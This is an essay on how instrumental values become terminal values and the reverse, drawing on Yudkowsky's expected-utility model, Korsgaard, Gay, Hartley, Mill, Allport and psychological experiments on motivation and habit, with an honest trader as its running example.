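# How instrumental values become terminal values, and the reverse, and what this means for ethical commitments

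## What it means for a value to be terminal or instrumental, and to change from one to the other

An instrumental value is something a person values because of what she expects it to lead to. Hardly anyone wants a dental appointment, for example, except for what it does for the teeth. A terminal value is something she values for its own sake, at least in part. Most parents want their children to be well, whether or not that leads to anything else. Older books call a terminal value a final end or an intrinsic good.

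The distinction between terminal and instrumental values appears in *The Republic*, Plato's dialogue on justice, where Glaucon sorts goods into three classes. People welcome joy and harmless pleasures for their own sake, and *A Fresh Start*, a modern commentary on the passage, calls these intrinsic goods. They accept exercise, medical treatment and money-making only for the reward. They want the third class of goods for both reasons, and Socrates places justice in this class. These classes describe people's reasons for valuing something at a given time, and those reasons can change. Someone who took up running on a doctor's orders may find ten years later that she would run anyway. John Stuart Mill thought that people had come to value both money and virtue as ends after first valuing them as means. This possibility matters for ethics because norms such as honesty and toleration may have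 begun as useful arrangements, and many people now hold to them for their own sake.

A trader may give full weight and describe her goods truthfully because honest dealing brings customers back. At first she values honesty much as she values a good sign over the door. Twenty years later she may be honest for a different or additional reason. To say whether and how her values have changed, we need a more exact account of instrumental and terminal values than the everyday words "means" and "end" provide.

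### Utilities and calculated worth

The sharpest version of the distinction comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, introduces it with the example of a man who wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia. He wants her to have the drug only because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her. But his wish that she live does not depend on what he expects her survival to lead to.

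Yudkowsky then builds a simple decision-maker out of four parts. There is a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies) and a list of possible actions (give the drug, withhold it). A utility function U attaches a number to each outcome, in this case 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. A conditional probability function supplies P(O | A), the chance of each outcome O given each action A; the sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. For each action the decision-maker works out the expected utility,

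EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

summing over all the outcomes, and picks the action that scores highest. Giving the drug scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

Terminal values are the numbers in U. Penicillin has no number in U, and its worth, 0.9, is calculated from U and the man's beliefs, so it changes when his beliefs change. If he learned that penicillin causes pneumonia, the drug's worth would collapse, but U would stay the same. The model leaves out intermediate steps, such as getting into the car to fetch the drug, because its actions lead straight to outcomes. A model that includes chains of causes can represent these steps. If B reliably leads to C, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming at B. B still matters only as a means to C, so a person who wants to get into her car in order to drive it will not tear the door off with a steam shovel.

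Nothing in this model turns a calculated worth into a utility. Yudkowsky compares the two to number types in a programming language that has no automatic conversion between them. An ideal agent of this sort could gather facts for a thousand years without coming to want penicillin for its own sake. In the model, a change from instrumental to terminal would be a new entry in the utility function, but this doesn't settle whether human beings undergo such a change. Yudkowsky grants that the human brain doesn't separate the two kinds of value well. For example, the belief that we should ban guns feels like the same sort of thing as the belief that we should save lives. One reader of the essay replied that people's instrumental values become terminal fairly easily, especially intense ones. John Dewey doubted the distinction itself, arguing that an end in one context is a means in another.

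Other values can outweigh a terminal value. The man would let his sister die, and would grieve over it, if saving her meant that a black hole would swallow the Earth. He would still value her life for its own sake. In the model, the outcome in which she recovers and the Earth perishes has a very low utility because it includes the loss of so much else that he cares about. A terminal value can also be weak. The trader might want honest dealing for its own sake, but so faintly that a modest bribe would persuade her to cheat.

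### The removal test

A person holds an instrumental value because she expects the thing she values to serve some further end. One way to identify such a value, which can be called the removal test, is to ask whether she would still want the thing if she were sure that it no longer served anything further. An example in *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) shows why this works. Kate is becoming a surgeon purely for the prestige. She would lose her reason to become one if she stopped caring about prestige or if surgery lost its standing, because in either case becoming a surgeon would no longer serve an end she has.

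Plato has a version of the test for justice. In the story now called *The Ring of Gyges*, a ring makes its wearer invisible, and Glaucon asks whether anyone who had such a ring would stay just. The trader can face a similar test without magic. On the last afternoon before she closes her shop for good, a stranger comes in who cannot tell short weight from full and will never find out. Repeat business and reputation no longer matter to her. If she sees no reason against giving short weight, her honesty is instrumental, but if she still wants to give full weight, something other than keeping customers motivates her.

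A stricter test is to offer the trader a pill that will let her cheat the stranger and remember having dealt fairly. If she refuses it because the stranger would still be cheated, she wants more than the clear conscience that a cynic would say is her only motive. The test draws on Yudkowsky's answer to a similar argument about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. He argues that if people cared only about their own states of mind, they would be indifferent between any two futures in which they felt the same.

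Whether somebody passes the removal test therefore depends on which results the question removes, and we learn little from a pass without knowing which they were. Aristotle says that we would choose honour, pleasure, understanding and every virtue even if nothing resulted from them, but that we also choose them for the sake of happiness. Kim, in *The Two Categorizations of Goods in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, calls these "hybrid goods" and argues that they are only partly independent of happiness. When misfortune keeps virtue from producing happiness, we still prefer to have it, partly for the happiness that it might yet produce and partly because vice brings misery. On Kim's reading, we would still value virtue without its actual results, but our reasons would still be connected to happiness.

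Hybrid goods are common outside Aristotle too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. A value counts as terminal if any part of it does not depend on results. The trader in mid-career may well value honesty in both ways, but her daily conduct will not show it, because love of honesty and love of her customers' business lead to the same act. They lead to different acts only in odd circumstances like the last afternoon.

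Some ends, which Schmidtz calls constitutive ends, are neither causes of a further end nor wanted for themselves. His example is a two-mile run by someone who wants exercise. The run is a form of exercise rather than a cause of it, and the runner will happily switch to a stationary bicycle that is easier on the knees. Weighing a particular bag of flour correctly is related to honesty in the same way. The trader would lose interest in the weighing if it stopped being a way of dealing fairly, but that does not show she treats it as a mere tool. To find out whether she values honesty for itself, one has to imagine honesty without its consequences and ask whether she would still value it.

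Someone can also pass the test out of habit, without holding the value at all. The trader may fill the scoop to the line on the last afternoon simply because she has done so forty thousand times. A woman who stutters has a disposition to stutter, as the encyclopedia's entry on desire points out, but nobody would say that she wants to. Someone who wants a thing will usually take whatever steps she believes will get it, including unfamiliar ones. She is also pleased to have it, sorry to lack it, and often thinks about it. So it helps to look at what the trader does when the scale breaks. If she borrows another, or adds a little extra to be safe, she has more than a habit.

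A judgement that someone reached long ago and never reopened can look terminal in much the same way. Two readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued over people who favour banning guns. One held that a visceral dislike of guns makes the ban an end in itself. The other replied that people who seem to treat the ban as an end are using a shorthand, having already made up their minds about what guns do, and that a visceral dislike is only a source of bias. If the ban is shorthand, a supporter should change her mind, perhaps slowly, once she really accepts that the consequences are not what she supposed, but she need not if the ban is a terminal value. People seldom become sure of such a thing just because they are asked to imagine it, so a refusal to change one's mind may show only that the person never really accepted the hypothetical.

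### Korsgaard's two distinctions

The removal test fails more thoroughly for mink coats. Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* quotes the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who observes that people who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas kept out the cold better. They do not want the coat merely for warmth, but if humans did not feel the cold, nobody would have thought of wanting one. Korsgaard concludes that people value luxurious instruments "for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness".

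Such a value is terminal with a condition attached, and the removal test alone will misclassify it. We also need to ask whether the person would accept a substitute that did the job equally well. Suppose the trader, while still in business, is offered a marketing scheme that would let her cheat customers and still bring them back as reliably as honesty does. If she refuses in disgust, but cheats the stranger on the last afternoon, then honesty is like the mink coat, something she values for its own sake but only while it is useful. Usefulness may also merely sustain her attachment to honesty, as company sustains a friendship, without being what she is attached to. The attachment would then fade once honesty stopped being useful, even though it was never an attachment to results.

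*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) argues that philosophers had confused two contrasts, one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness and the other between final and instrumental goods. A thing is intrinsically good if it has its value in itself, and extrinsically good if it gets its value from some other source. A good is final if people value it for its own sake, and instrumental if they value it for the sake of something else. The usual pairing of "intrinsic" with "instrumental" takes one word from each contrast. Separating the two contrasts shows that a thing can be a final good even if its value comes from outside it. Korsgaard's examples include a coat that people value for its own sake, but whose value comes from cold weather, money and fashion.

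Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but corrects the details. Korsgaard had treated "instrumental" only as a way people value things. But penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anyone knew it, so a thing can also be instrumentally valuable without anyone valuing it as a means. Langton also describes a husband who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, rather than for its effects or simply for itself. Chappell's *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) takes a more generous view of mementos, holding that they connect us with someone we care about and that we value that connection in its own right. If the trader keeps to full weight because her father did, her motive is of this sort. It is clearly not instrumental, and whether we call it terminal depends on whether we treat the tie to her father as part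 of what she values or as a reason outside it.

### Valuing a thing and the thing's being valuable

Langton's correction shows that valuing a thing is distinct from the thing's being valuable, and that either can occur without the other. Money is good only for what it buys, but the miser foolishly loves it for itself. A worn-out teddy bear may have no value at all and still be precious to a child for its own sake.

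It is easy to accept that people can come to value terminally what they once valued instrumentally. The miser presumably wanted money for ordinary reasons at first. Philosophers disagree about whether the money itself could become good for its own sake, and the answer depends on what goodness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the older positions. Thomas Hobbes held that a person's desire for a thing makes it good, so a change in the desire would also change the goodness. G. E. Moore held that intrinsic goodness depends only on a thing's intrinsic nature, and proposed finding it by imagining the thing existing in complete isolation. On Moore's view, the miser's change of heart does not make the money intrinsically good. Korsgaard's position is between these two, since she allows that a thing can be good because people take an interest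 in it as an end.

The test case in the recent literature is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen is now valuable for its own sake because of how Lincoln used it. This would be a change in the value of the object itself, since a tool no longer in use would have gained a value beyond its usefulness. Tucker argues that this cannot be right. On his argument, if the pen has final value, it has it because it was instrumentally valuable, and it was instrumentally valuable because freeing slaves was valuable. This "because" relation is transitive, so the pen's value derives from the value of something else and is therefore not final.

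The encyclopedia entry describes a possible kind of final value that a thing has because it is a means, whatever the worth of the end it served. This would block Tucker's second step, but it would also have the awkward result that we have as much reason to value a pen that signed a decree of enslavement as we have to value Lincoln's. Tucker makes a similar point about a dress of Princess Diana's, which would surely lose some of its value if Diana had been a villain.

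Tucker also accuses the defenders of such examples of sliding from "valued" to "valuable". Some people love what others hate, so if being valued as an end were enough for final goodness, the same thing would be both finally good and finally bad. This objection has less force against Korsgaard (2025), who maintains in *Natural History of the Good Selections* that whatever is good must be good for someone. On that view, the dress could be good for an admirer and bad for a neighbour without contradiction. Tucker anticipates this reply and answers that final value has always meant value from no one's particular point of view. That disagreement is about the nature of goodness, and more examples will not settle it. It also does not affect the psychological claim, since Tucker agrees that an admirer may value the dress as more than a means.

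### What counts as a conversion

A conversion is a change in how one person values one thing. An instrumental value becomes terminal when she goes from valuing the thing only for the results she expects from it to valuing it at least partly for itself. The reverse happens when she stops valuing it for itself and values it only for its results.

At first, the trader is honest only for business reasons. If she comes to value honest dealing for itself while still counting on returning customers, she has added a terminal value to an instrumental one. If a new road fills the town with travellers who never come back, and she stays honest although it no longer pays, the terminal value has replaced the instrumental one. If she instead loses her feeling for honesty but keeps the business reasons, the conversion has gone the other way, from terminal to instrumental. If she loses both, she has stopped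 valuing honesty, which is not a conversion.

The definition covers only changes within a single holder. Suppose the trader's grandson takes over the shop, having been taught by his parents from infancy that cheating is shameful. His honesty is a terminal value with commercial origins, but he never held it as a means, so he has not undergone a conversion. Much of what people loosely describe as a useful norm "becoming" an end in itself could be of this kind, where the change happens from one generation to the next.

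Replacing one means with another is different from a value changing between instrumental and terminal, because the end stays the same. In Yudkowsky's example, a planner intends to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, hears that an earthquake has destroyed the stock, and orders a chocolate pizza instead. He no longer wants to drive and now wants to telephone, but his goal of getting chocolate is unchanged. Similarly, a trader who gives up honesty for advertising because advertising draws more customers has only changed the means of attracting them.

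It is harder to tell whether someone has undergone a conversion, in which her values change, or has only discovered what she already valued. People do not keep a record of how their values arose. Yudkowsky calls the attempt to reconstruct that history "cognitive archaeology", and misleading dilemmas can lead it to false conclusions. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, explains that people commonly mistake a means for an end when the means reliably accompanies the end it serves. Someone who believes that she values biodiversity for itself might find that she does not mind losing a rare rodent whose disappearance would make no difference to anyone or anything. She has then learned something about herself, but her values may not have changed. People can also mistake an end for a means. A trader who always said that honesty was good business may discover on her last afternoon of trading that she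 had cared about it for itself from the start. If she gives a stranger full weight that afternoon, this is evidence of what she values that day. It is evidence of a conversion only if she would have cheated him in the same situation on some earlier day.

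## How habit and association make a means wanted for its own sake

The trader may have come to value honesty for itself after first adopting it as a business practice. One old explanation for such a change is that a means which keeps bringing pleasure eventually pleases by itself. John Gay, an English clergyman, proposed this in 1731 in a short dissertation on virtue, first published as the preface to a translated treatise on the problem of evil.

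### Gay and Hartley on acquired ends

*John Gay* (Schneewind, 2012) describes the difficulty that Gay needed the idea to resolve. Gay believed that all voluntary action aims at some benefit to the person acting, but also that virtue requires acting for the good of others. He granted that it seems to people that they do this. His contemporary Francis Hutcheson had concluded that people have a moral sense, which approves of virtue without regard to self-interest. Gay wanted to explain the same facts without a moral sense.

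Albee's *A History of English Utilitarianism* (1901) reproduces passages in which Gay compares deciding how to act with checking a proof. Nobody who checks a proof traces every line back to the axioms, because it is enough to reach a result already known to be true. Similarly, we stop deliberating once we see that an action serves some familiar means to happiness. Gay calls these stopping points "resting places", and thinks we use them so often that we forget why we adopted them and mistake them for first principles. A dandy who wants only to please by his dress and a student who wants only knowledge are not thinking about happiness, though Gay holds that it remains the ultimate end of both.

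Gay then describes a different process, in which we notice that a thing can promote our happiness and attach pleasure to the idea of it, until the idea cannot come to mind without the pleasure. His main example is money, which some people first want for what it buys and later pursue to the exclusion of everything else. He asks why philosophers who believe in a moral sense have not also proposed a "pecuniary sense."

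Only attached pleasure seems to make a means wanted for its own sake. A resting place is a shortcut that relies on an earlier conclusion. If the student became convinced that her studies would make her and everyone else miserable, she ought to give them up, because the conclusion she was relying on would have turned out to be false. But an attached pleasure can survive after a person has recalled the original reason and found that it no longer applies. Gay did not distinguish the two, perhaps because both hide self-interest.

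Gay did not think there was anything moral about the process. Lustila (2017) points out in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* that Gay also used it to explain envy, and that he regarded such habitual knowledge as a prejudice that people rarely examine and find hard to root out. Gay also allowed that people pick up associations from one another, so that a son often inherits his father's vices and political party along with the estate. The trader's grandson, who never held honesty as a means, would be an example. Albee suspected that Gay passed over this point quickly because it threatened his main theory. If people can acquire an attachment directly by imitation, fewer attachments need to be explained by association within the individual.

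The physician David Hartley credited Gay with the suggestion that started his work, and he developed it into a general theory of the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley*, he used "association" first for processes in the brain and then for the linking and fusing of thoughts and emotions that these processes produce. Hartley's *Observations on Man* (1749) takes the love of money as its clearest case, since no child is born with it. A child learns that coins buy sweets and toys. She sees that other people value money and admire those who have it, and that the rich often have fine clothes and grand houses. Each experience attaches a little more desire to the idea of money, and eventually she will choose a coin over many pleasures she could have immediately.

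Since these experiences continue throughout life, Hartley had to explain why not everyone becomes a miser. He answers that "counter associations" hold back the love of money. Young people have strong desires for particular things, and each time they spend money on one, they become less reluctant to part with it. Observant people notice how little money does against death, disease and contempt. Someone absorbed in learning or fame has no room for avarice. He infers that the love of money should generally grow with age, especially in people who can no longer enjoy what they used to spend it on, and that looking at large sums should strengthen it. He also notes that most people feel differently about the same sum in gold, in silver and in notes. Apart from convenience, someone who valued money only for what it buys would have no reason to feel differently about them.

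Hartley explains the love of duty in the same way, but gives it more sources. Parents and teachers describe virtue in words that already please the child, such as "noble" and "worthy of praise". Temperance improves our health, and others return our kindness. We benefit from other people's virtues, come to love those people, and then love the virtues apart from any advantage to ourselves. Believers also connect duty with the hope of heaven, until duty pleases them even when they aren't thinking of heaven. Eventually a person may love and hate things merely because he ought to.

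Hartley challenged defenders of an inborn moral sense to produce a single moral judgement that arises without earlier associations. The challenge is hard to meet partly because, on his own account, some associations form so early and become so strong that they look exactly like instincts. An observer therefore cannot tell whether an adult's honesty comes from instinct or association, so Hartley's theory needs support from cases in which someone saw the attachment grow.

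### Mill on money, virtue and the will

John Stuart Mill takes up the argument about money in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), where he tries to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. By happiness he means pleasure and the absence of pain. His evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it, so he must show that they desire nothing but happiness as an end. Virtue is an obvious counterexample, and Mill accepts that some people want it for itself and not only as a means.

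Mill's example is money, which in itself is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy. Yet the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and it may keep growing while the desires that money could satisfy fade. The same happens with power and fame, although they also give some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural to them. In all these cases, Mill says, what was once an instrument of happiness has become part of happiness. He thinks of happiness as a "concrete whole" whose parts include music and health. The miser wants money as part of his happiness rather than as a means to it. Having it makes him happy, or he thinks it would, and lacking it makes him unhappy.

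Mill's last case is virtue. He claims that people originally wanted it only because it tended to bring pleasure and protect them from pain. Through association, some people came to want it for its own sake, as intensely as anyone wants anything. Virtue differs from money, power and fame in how the desire for it affects other people. The love of money may well make someone a menace to his neighbours, while nothing makes him as great a blessing to them as a disinterested love of virtue.

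Mill concludes that the principle of utility itself requires people to love virtue for its own sake. He holds that a mind is in the state most conducive to general happiness only if it loves virtue even in cases where virtue does no good. Suppose the trader is honest only when she calculates that honesty will do more good than cheating. Her customers then depend on calculations she makes in a hurry and with a personal stake in the result. They would be safer with someone who simply cares about dealing fairly. So there can be an instrumental reason to have a terminal value, and a utilitarian can recommend on utilitarian grounds that the trader come to value honesty for its own sake. But she can't follow that recommendation by thinking about its purpose each time she deals with a customer, because she would then be calculating again.

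Mill next considers the objection that people of settled character carry out their purposes without thinking of any pleasure, and go on even when the pleasure has shrunk or the pains outweigh it. He agrees that they do, and explains it by distinguishing will from desire. He calls will "the child of desire" and says it stops depending on desire only when habit controls it instead. We may at first will a thing because we desire it, and later desire it only because we will it, or no longer desire it at all. Mill argues that to strengthen a weak will to do right, one must first make the person find virtue pleasant or its absence painful, and that habit then makes the person's conduct more constant than feelings could.

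So for Mill, repetition can produce either an acquired desire or a fixed purpose. A trader with the acquired desire takes pleasure in honest dealing itself, while a fixed purpose keeps her honest even on days when it gives her no pleasure. Mill says the fixed purpose is good only as a means, and it is useful because people need to be able to rely on each other and on themselves. He adds that a thing's being habitual is no reason to presume it is good in itself. People can also have habits that go against their considered preferences, and his examples include vicious indulgence.

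### Whether a means can become part of an end

G. E. Moore rejects this account in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks whether the coins that a miser loves are part of the miser's pleasant feelings. If they are, Moore says, we may as well say that this table is the same thing as this room. He thinks Mill contradicts himself by saying that money is desirable only as a means and also that people desire it for itself, since Mill's own test for whether something is desirable as an end is whether people desire it as an end. Moore says Mill escapes the contradiction by pretending that a means to an end is the same as a part of that end, which destroys the distinction between means and ends on which his hedonism rests. Moore traces the problem to a confusion between what people desire and what is worth desiring.

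Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian himself, had taken the same words for careless phrasing in a popular book. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and freedom from pain, so he cannot mean that money is either. In the same passage he speaks of "sources" of happiness, which Sidgwick thought closer to his meaning. Mill wanted to distinguish two states of mind. In one, a person values money only for what it can buy. In the other, the person gets pleasure from knowing they have money, apart from any thought of spending it.

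On Sidgwick's reading, Mill need not treat coins as literally part of the miser's state of mind, but the reading creates another difficulty. If the miser wants money for the pleasure of knowing that he has it, then money still seems to be a means to pleasure, though a more direct one. John Skorupski gives a better defence in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005). He takes Mill to hold that when we think of a thing as enjoyable, we desire it for itself and not for the enjoyment. A generous woman looks forward to giving a present, and not to the enjoyment she will get out of it, so she doesn't want to give merely because she wants to be pleased. In this sense, giving is a part of her happiness.

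This seems right as psychology, and an account of conversion needs it. A trader who enjoys honest dealing may still refuse a pill that would let her cheat a stranger and remember having been fair, because she enjoys actually being fair. Mill sometimes writes as though he missed this point. He says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because the consciousness of having it is a pleasure, or the consciousness of lacking it is a pain. A pill could supply that pleasure and remove that pain without making anyone virtuous.

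Moore's complaint about the desired and the desirable is harder to answer. Skorupski replies that Mill never claimed to deduce one from the other, and was only appealing to what people acknowledge as an end in theory and in practice. Even so, if desiring money for itself were enough to make it worth having for itself, a miser's coins would have become good when he came to desire them that way, which few people believe. One can drop that part of Mill's argument, and hedonism with it, and still hold that association turns means into ends. Moore's paraphrase also leaves out the change over time. Mill describes something that was once a means and has since become more than that, and a person can without contradiction want money only as a means at twenty and also for itself at seventy.

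### Motives that outlive their origins

Mill said that only self-observation and the observation of others could settle the matter. Seventy years later the psychologist Gordon Allport collected such observations, along with some from laboratories, in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He opposed theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts, as William McDougall's did, or to the sexual drive, as psychoanalysts did. One such theory derived a bric-a-brac collector's zeal from the parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but argued that they then stop depending on those earlier motives. He described the remaining bond as "historical, not functional", like the bond between a tree and its seed.

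He gives three everyday examples. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though careful work earns him no praise and costs him money. A young mother looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the neighbours and the law, comes to love him, and sticks by him decades later, when he has become a criminal and the neighbours blame her for indulging him. Each example amounts to a removal test, since the original payoff has gone and the motive remains.

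Allport also cites experiments in which rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often kept performing it when full. Other rats, trained on a long, difficult path to a goal, kept using it for a time after they had learned a short, easy one. Olson put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears twice, four days apart, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the first application, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making far more cleaning movements than untreated animals. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept to the faster pace when the bonus ended.

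The problem with this evidence is that it combines different kinds of cases. Olson's rats kept repeating a movement, but there is no reason to think that they valued clean ears. Allport's list also includes phobias, stammers, tics and a drinker's recurrent craving, which people often want to be rid of. These cases show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the person has acquired a new end, as the workman and the mother seem to have done.

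Another of his cases may not involve association at all. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoted to the subject for life. The convenient hour may have only brought her into the room, where she found out what the subject was like. The same could be true of honesty. A trader who deals fairly for business reasons has twenty years to see what trust does for buyers and sellers, and she might come to value honesty because she understands it better. Gay and Hartley's view rules this out, because it holds that whatever worth honesty has for her must come from something she associated with it.

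### The fusion of means and ends

Psychologists have recently returned to the older idea of means becoming joined to ends, and tried to say when it happens. In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019) describe a long tradition in the social sciences that separates means sharply from ends and treats the connection between them as arbitrary, so that any other means would do as well. They contrast this tradition with forty years of research on intrinsic motivation, psychologists' term for doing something as an end in itself.

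Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that an activity becomes intrinsically motivating when a person's mind fuses it with the goal it serves. Fusion comes in degrees, and it spreads the feelings associated with the goal to the activity. They name four conditions that promote fusion: the activity and the goal have occurred together many times; the activity is connected with that goal in particular, and few other things are connected with the goal; the two resemble each other; and the goal is achieved soon after the activity.

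Hartley recognized the role of repetition, and the other conditions for association help to predict which means people will come to want for their own sake. The trader's honesty has accompanied good business thousands of times, but so have her advertising, prices and location, and the reward for an honest sale may come months later, when the customer returns. On this theory, her honesty should become only weakly associated with profit. It should become much more strongly associated with the customer's thanks or the pleasure of a friendly exchange, which follow at once and are similar in kind to fair dealing. If she comes to love honesty, these rewards may explain it better than the money does.

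Timing is the easiest condition for experimenters to manipulate. In a study published in 2018, Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach gave some people an immediate bonus for a task and made others wait for it. Those who got it sooner showed more intrinsic motivation, seemingly because they associated the task more closely with its reward. Neither the size of the bonus nor any change in how important people thought it was explained the difference. In *The Means–Ends Fusion Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2023), Woolley and Fishbach describe intrinsic motivation as occurring "when the means and the ends collide".

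A means that has fused with its end is not quite a terminal value, however. Fishbach and Woolley (2022), in *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of an employee so absorbed in pursuing a bonus that the pursuit feels like an end in itself. Without the bonus, the employee might well stop. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* counts someone as intrinsically motivated when she cannot separate a pursuit from its benefits, in thought or in time. A terminal value is one she would keep even if the two were separated. Fusion may be how many means start to become terminal values, and it would explain why people find it hard to imagine whether they would still want a pursuit without its benefits. A questionnaire about how much someone enjoys a pursuit cannot show whether she would still value it once the benefits were gone.

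### Collecting points

People can start pursuing a means at the expense of its end within minutes. In 2003 Christopher Hsee and colleagues offered participants a choice between a shorter task, which earned vanilla ice cream, and a slightly longer one, which earned pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. Other participants had the same choice, except that the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100, and they could use the points only to get ice cream, 60 for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. Most of them chose the longer task, though people generally liked vanilla better. Hsee and colleagues called this medium maximisation, where a medium is a token, such as points or money, whose only worth is what people can trade it for.

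In 2013, Hsee and other colleagues studied people who earn more than they can use. Participants listened to pleasant music and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They knew they would have only the next few minutes to eat the chocolates and could not take any away. Those who earned at a high rate collected about eleven on average and ate about four.

The participants may not have wanted points for their own sake, as a miser wants money. Hsee and colleagues explained the points result as an illusion in which the longer task looked more rewarding than it was because 100 is more than 60. On that explanation, the participants still wanted a good outcome but misjudged how to get it, which makes points a resting place in Gay's sense. They also had only a few minutes to become attached to the points. Exams, games and wages may have already taught them to like high scores,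 but the experiment did not separate that liking from the error. To separate them, one would have to see whether participants still wanted the extra points after being told that they were about to work longer for a flavour they liked less.

### Telling a valued means from a habit

Allport's well-fed rats were an early, rough version of what psychologists now call an outcome-devaluation experiment. The experimenter teaches an animal to do something for a reward, spoils the reward, and sees whether the animal still does it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then put each rat off one of the two kinds by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it had eaten that kind. When they gave the rats the lever again, they withheld the pellets so that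 the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Rats pressed less if they had been put off the pellets they had worked for than if they had been put off the free ones. They were treating the lever as a means to the food, and how much they pressed depended on whether they still wanted it.

Rats that had earned 100 pellets before Adams spoiled the food pressed the lever less, as before, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food he had left alone. Psychologists took the result as a model of how a purposeful action becomes a habit. Mill had described a similar change, in which desire stops controlling the will.

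Habits have proved harder to produce through training in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had pressed a key for a snack over three days kept pressing once they were full of that snack, while people with one day's practice pressed less. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, using versions of four published tasks. Extra practice did not make people less responsive to a drop in the outcome's value. Four laboratories ran a joint preregistered experiment and in 2022 also reported no overall effect of the amount of training. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggested that practice did produce habits in people who were under little stress.

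Habits do show up when people have no time to think. In a 2019 experiment, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise pressing a particular key for each symbol over many days, then changed which key went with which symbol. When the volunteers had to answer within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old key. With slightly more time, they could override the habit and press the right one.

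The trader may give full weight on her last afternoon merely out of habit. The failures to induce habits in volunteers don't rule this out, because she has had twenty years of practice, far more than any laboratory provides. But habit is a much weaker explanation if she first stops to consider that the stranger would never know if she gave short weight.

Like the removal test, the devaluation test cannot by itself distinguish habit from a terminal value, because either can keep an action going after its payoff has gone. Seeing whether the subject will take an unfamiliar step helps to separate them. In 2005, John Parkinson and colleagues paired a light with sugar, made the sugar repellent to rats, and then gave the rats a lever that turned on the light. The rats learned to press it. Old habit could not explain this, because they had never pressed that lever before, and the light no longer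 signalled anything they would eat. The light had kept some of the appeal it got from the sugar, which is roughly what Gay thought happened with money. A rat's interest in a light is very different from a conviction about fair dealing, but a trader who borrows a scale when her own breaks gives the same kind of evidence.

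## How deliberation creates and revises final ends

If Gay and Mill were right, the trader grew to love honesty without ever deciding to. Reasoning might seem unable to produce such a love, since it appears to tell people only how to get what they already want. Schmidtz begins his essay on choosing ends by quoting Bertrand Russell's remark that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". The usual model of rational choice in the social sciences also takes a person's ends as given and covers only how well she chooses means to them, so every chain of justification stops at some end that has no justification itself.

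Schmidtz argues, using only ordinary means-end reasoning, that people can have good reasons for choosing even their final ends. If his argument works, someone can set out to acquire a terminal value because having it would be useful.

### Kate chooses a career

Kate, the surgeon who wanted only prestige, has a different motive in the main version of her story. As a teenager, she wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She wants a career and the goals that come with one. She eventually chooses medicine, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery as an end in itself, whatever her other reasons. Schmidtz calls her teenage aim a maieutic end, which is an end a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery and recalls how Socrates taught, by helping students give birth to knowledge they already had. Other maieutic ends include finding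 a spouse and, for a student, finding a subject to study.

Schmidtz argues that choosing an end and pursuing it are different things, and that a person can have a different reason for each. Surgery is Kate's final end if she now pursues it for its own sake, even if she chose it in order to have a career. He is replying to the objection that her reason for choosing surgery must also be her reason for pursuing it, which would make surgery an instrumental end.

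Her wish to find a career also differs from a wish for prestige. If she operated for the sake of prestige, she would have to keep wanting it for as long as she went on operating. Her wish to find a career ends once she finds one, and she still wants to be a surgeon. She may go on valuing having a career, but Schmidtz distinguishes valuing something from having it as a goal. For example, he values his car all the time, but has to pursue it only if the parking brake fails on a hill.

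Scott MacDonald suggested a subtler objection to Schmidtz. Someone who chooses a thing as a final end presumably does so because she thinks it is good in itself. That is also her reason for pursuing it, so her reasons for choosing the end and for pursuing it must be the same. Schmidtz answers that whether they are the same is a question about human psychology, which no definition can settle. He writes partly because he loves writing, but he may have nurtured that love because he knew that it helps people get jobs at research universities. If his original reason had to remain his reason, he could not want to write after he retired, which is hard to believe. Similarly, a student who is unsure about every subject may choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself, though she doesn't yet.

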